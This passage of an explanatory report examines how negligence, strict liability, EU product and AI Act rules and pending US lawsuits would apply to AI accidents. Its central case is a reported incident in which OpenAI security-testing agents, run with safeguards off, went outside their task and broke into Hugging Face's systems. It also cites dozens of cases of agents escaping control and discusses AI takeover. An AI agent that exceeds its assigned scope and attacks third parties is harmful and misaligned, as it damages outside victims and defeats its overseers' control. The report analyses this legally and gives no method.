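To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. She doesn't have to show that the details were foreseeable. A shop that leaves oil on its floor is liable to the customer who slips, even though nobody could have predicted which customer it would be. Similarly, to find the harm foreseeable, a court would only need to find that OpenAI could have foreseen that agents told to break into software might get out and break into someone else's software, not that it could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

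The best-known account of reasonable care comes from an American case of 1947 about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution and L is the size of the harm. P is the probability of the harm or, in the modern reading, how much the precaution would lower that probability. Suppose a security test costs $1 million and monitoring it would add 20%, or $200,000. If monitoring would lower the chance of a $10 million break-in by five percentage points, it would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, so leaving it out would be negligent. If a weaker model would escape only one time in a hundred, monitoring would prevent at most $100,000 of harm on average, and the company could reasonably leave it out. The legal standard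 of care therefore rises with the model's capability, as the oversight view requires.

A negligence rule also rewards what the oversight view recommends, because a company that gives its AI checkable tasks and supervises it well pays nothing if an accident happens anyway. Supporters of limits see this as the rule's main defect, since victims bear the loss from accidents that no care could have prevented. The economist Steven Shavell identified a related problem in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Courts usually judge how carefully someone acted, not how often. A careful driver doesn't pay for the accidents she still causes, so the law gives her no reason to drive less. It likewise gives a careful AI company no reason to train fewer models.

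### Europe's duties of oversight

The EU AI Act spells out part of what reasonable care means for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A bank whose reviewer cannot read the code he approves would clearly break Article 26 if its system counted as high-risk, though ordinary payment software probably does not count.

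Neither duty applies yet. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Italy has gone further than the Act by making it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI where this endangers life or safety. The Italian decree has been in force since 30 September 2026, but the new crime may have little effect until the European duties apply.

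A separate code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models deals with who is responsible for risk inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer following the code must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. After an accident, these assignments would make it harder for each manager to say that the risk was somebody else's job.

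### Software as a product

Product liability lies between negligence and full strict liability. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

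The European Union's revised directive extends this rule to software, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules.

The directive takes some account of the capability gap by making it easier for claimants to prove their case, since they can rarely explain how a neural network went wrong. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

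However, the directive leaves out many of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that only natural persons can claim, so a company whose servers an agent has wrecked cannot. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so a saver whose agent loses her money has no claim, though a patient injured by a faulty medical agent does. Manufacturers can also generally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence protects developers in the case that most worries supporters of limits, a hidden fault that no overseer could have found.

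Countries also have to write the directive into their own law, and some are late. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany was well advanced and Spain at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. People normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the national law. Britain is further behind. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software as a product, and it expects to publish its final report late in 2027.

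A second proposed European law, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims who sue for negligence by letting courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. The 2026 incidents have reopened the question. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who is responsible for harm that AI causes during testing, before it is on sale, which a law about marketed products handles badly. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing back AI liability rules.

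In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill has not become law, and it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Swenson (2026) wrote in November, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI but might change course under its new Democratic majority.

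### California's AB 316

AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This addresses one version of the responsibility gap, since a company could no longer claim that an AI agent's unexpected decision broke the link between the company and the victim.

But AB 316 removes only the defence that the AI agent acted on its own, and doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the company can still argue that someone else was partly at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable. It becomes harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable as the press reports more incidents.

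### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for the keeper of a tiger has a modern relative in the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Many courts follow the summaries of the law that the American Law Institute publishes as Restatements. Under the third Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if

1. it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
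2. it is not in common use.

Someone who claims that advanced AI is dangerous and that nobody can reliably control it is asserting the first element almost word for word. They are saying that the risk remains even with reasonable care.

Developers' own warnings are therefore useful to claimants. A company that has publicly warned it might lose control of its systems will find it harder to argue in court that ordinary care makes them safe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes a complaint that relies heavily on such statements, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. But most of these warnings concern future systems, and a claimant has to show that the activity that harmed her was abnormally dangerous.

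The second element depends on how a court describes the activity. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, and fewer still run hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards off. An activity can still count as common when few companies do it. The Restatement treats supplying electricity as common because it reaches nearly every building. AI companies could make the same argument about their models, but it would be harder to make about a security test that no customer sees.

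Courts have also been slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the chemical had leaked because someone was careless with the car, so negligence law could deal with it. A judge who thinks better monitoring would have stopped an AI agent from causing harm could also conclude that negligence law is enough.

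### When nobody can pay

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes but does not forbid it to build dangerous AI. This deters the company only if it could pay for the damage. Suppose a company with $50 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would remove the whole risk, even though the safeguard would prevent ten times that amount in expected harm.

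Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, offers a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and make companies pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes modest harm in a way that shows it could have caused enormous harm, he would have courts add punitive damages for the risk that was too large to insure, even if nobody had acted maliciously. He would make the award larger where precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Otherwise, companies might learn only to avoid small, embarrassing accidents.

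In a simplified version of the proposal, the punitive damages for each small accident would be

D = q × L / p

where q is the chance of the catastrophe, L is the uninsurable harm it would do, and p is the chance of a small accident that leads to a lawsuit. Suppose that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people and a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. If each life counts for $10 million, the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, and the damages should be $1 billion. A large AI company could pay that, and would try hard to avoid it.

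The same formula fails for the risks that supporters of limits fear most. At $10 million a life, the death of eight billion people counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the damages for each small accident come to $80 billion. If it is 1%, they come to $800 trillion, more than all the wealth in the world. The company would go bankrupt at the first accident whether its risk was 1% or 10%, so the threat of damages would give it no reason to prefer the lower figure. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first. If a system behaves well until it can take over, there may be no earlier accident to sue over and no working court after the takeover.

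American constitutional law is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful. If the small accident did $10 million of harm, punitive damages would normally have to be less than $100 million, a tenth of what the first example requires.

Weil would also make companies carry insurance. An insurer has a reason to inspect a company's safeguards and charge more if they are poor, so companies would pay for bad oversight before anyone got hurt. The United States already requires each nuclear reactor site to carry about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at roughly that level, so the public bears the risk of any costs above it.

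Insurance for AI would have a similar limit. Insurers can cover many separate accidents because premiums from customers who don't have accidents pay for those who do, but copies of one faulty model might fail everywhere in the same week. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports a lawsuit's claim that Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

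For harms above this ceiling, the law has to act beforehand. A government can require a licence and refuse it until the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. If no developer could show this for some kind of system, the rule would in practice ban such systems. Someone who believes that control is impossible and failure irreversible therefore needs more than strict liability, which works only if someone survives to sue and the defendant can pay. Strict liability is still a good rule for smaller accidents, and developers who are confident in their safeguards should expect it to cost them little.

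### The break-in under each rule

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant for the July attack. The table shows how it would fare under each rule.

| Rule | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main difficulty | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI took too little care and caused foreseeable harm | Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss | OpenAI or its insurer |
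| California's computer crime law | OpenAI knowingly got into its systems, or caused someone to, without permission | Whether anyone at OpenAI knew | OpenAI, including the cost of checking the damage |
| EU oversight duties | Nothing, because regulators enforce them | Not yet in force, and meant for other kinds of system | Nobody |
| Revised EU product directive | A defect, damage and a causal link | Only people can claim, and the attack came too early | Nobody |
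| Strict liability for abnormal danger | A highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care, in an uncommon activity | Little physical harm, and better care might have prevented the attack | OpenAI or its insurer |
| Weil's punitive damages | The same, plus the size of the uninsurable risk | Courts normally require malice or something close to it | OpenAI |

Negligence looks like the easiest of these cases to make on the facts. OpenAI ran the test without many of its safeguards and despite earlier warnings. It also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm before the breach, which would help to show that a practical precaution existed. OpenAI could reply that it developed the monitoring only with hindsight.

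The same facts make strict liability harder to establish. If monitoring would have prevented the attack, the risk did not remain despite reasonable care. A claimant can argue both negligence and strict liability, but evidence for one tends to undermine the other. If OpenAI defended itself against a negligence claim by arguing that no reasonable precaution would have contained such agents, it would help the claimant prove that the test was abnormally dangerous.

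Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. According to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation. Liability rules don't deter anyone if victims don't sue, and start-ups may be reluctant to sue a company whose models or goodwill they need.

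### Lawsuits and inquiries so far

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, brought the first lawsuit over the break-in. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. That law requires knowledge, and LASST claims that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Many of the agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, but an agent is not an employee or a legal person, and AB 316 doesn't attribute an agent's knowledge to the company. LASST may therefore have to rely on what the staff learned from the warnings in May and June.

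LASST must also show that it suffered an injury itself. It argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted at least 200 hours. LASST is seeking court orders against unauthorised access and unsafe practices, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

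Two more cases reached the same San Francisco court in November, and they correspond closely to the two positions. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that the companies are building systems they cannot control. The nonprofits want a judge to forbid any system more capable than each company's best current model. Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone for failing to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blaming a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

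Bonta's suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A growing capability gap is already part of a legal argument that a company should have taken more care.

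The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named defendants, 80 incidents would lead to a penalty of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Another way of counting, such as one violation per misleading statement, could produce a much larger sum. The orders to change its practices and give up profits are probably the greater threat to OpenAI.

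OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This would be a weak defence in a negligence case. In 1932 Judge Hand upheld a ruling against the owners of two tugboats. The tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution.

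Other states want to restrict development too. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. They want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

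Official inquiries have so far produced mostly requests for information. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded answers about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bot Mutiny, summarising other outlets, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and that the EU's AI Office has asked both companies for information. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but some of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that was already public.

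By mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims in that month's suits. The nonprofits' case is the most demanding for a judge, who would have to find the companies' work unlawful although no statute forbids it. The judge would then have to decide which new models count as more capable, a question that regulators and evaluators have not settled. Companies that slow down voluntarily also face a legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The antitrust waiver in Amodei's plan is meant to remove that risk.
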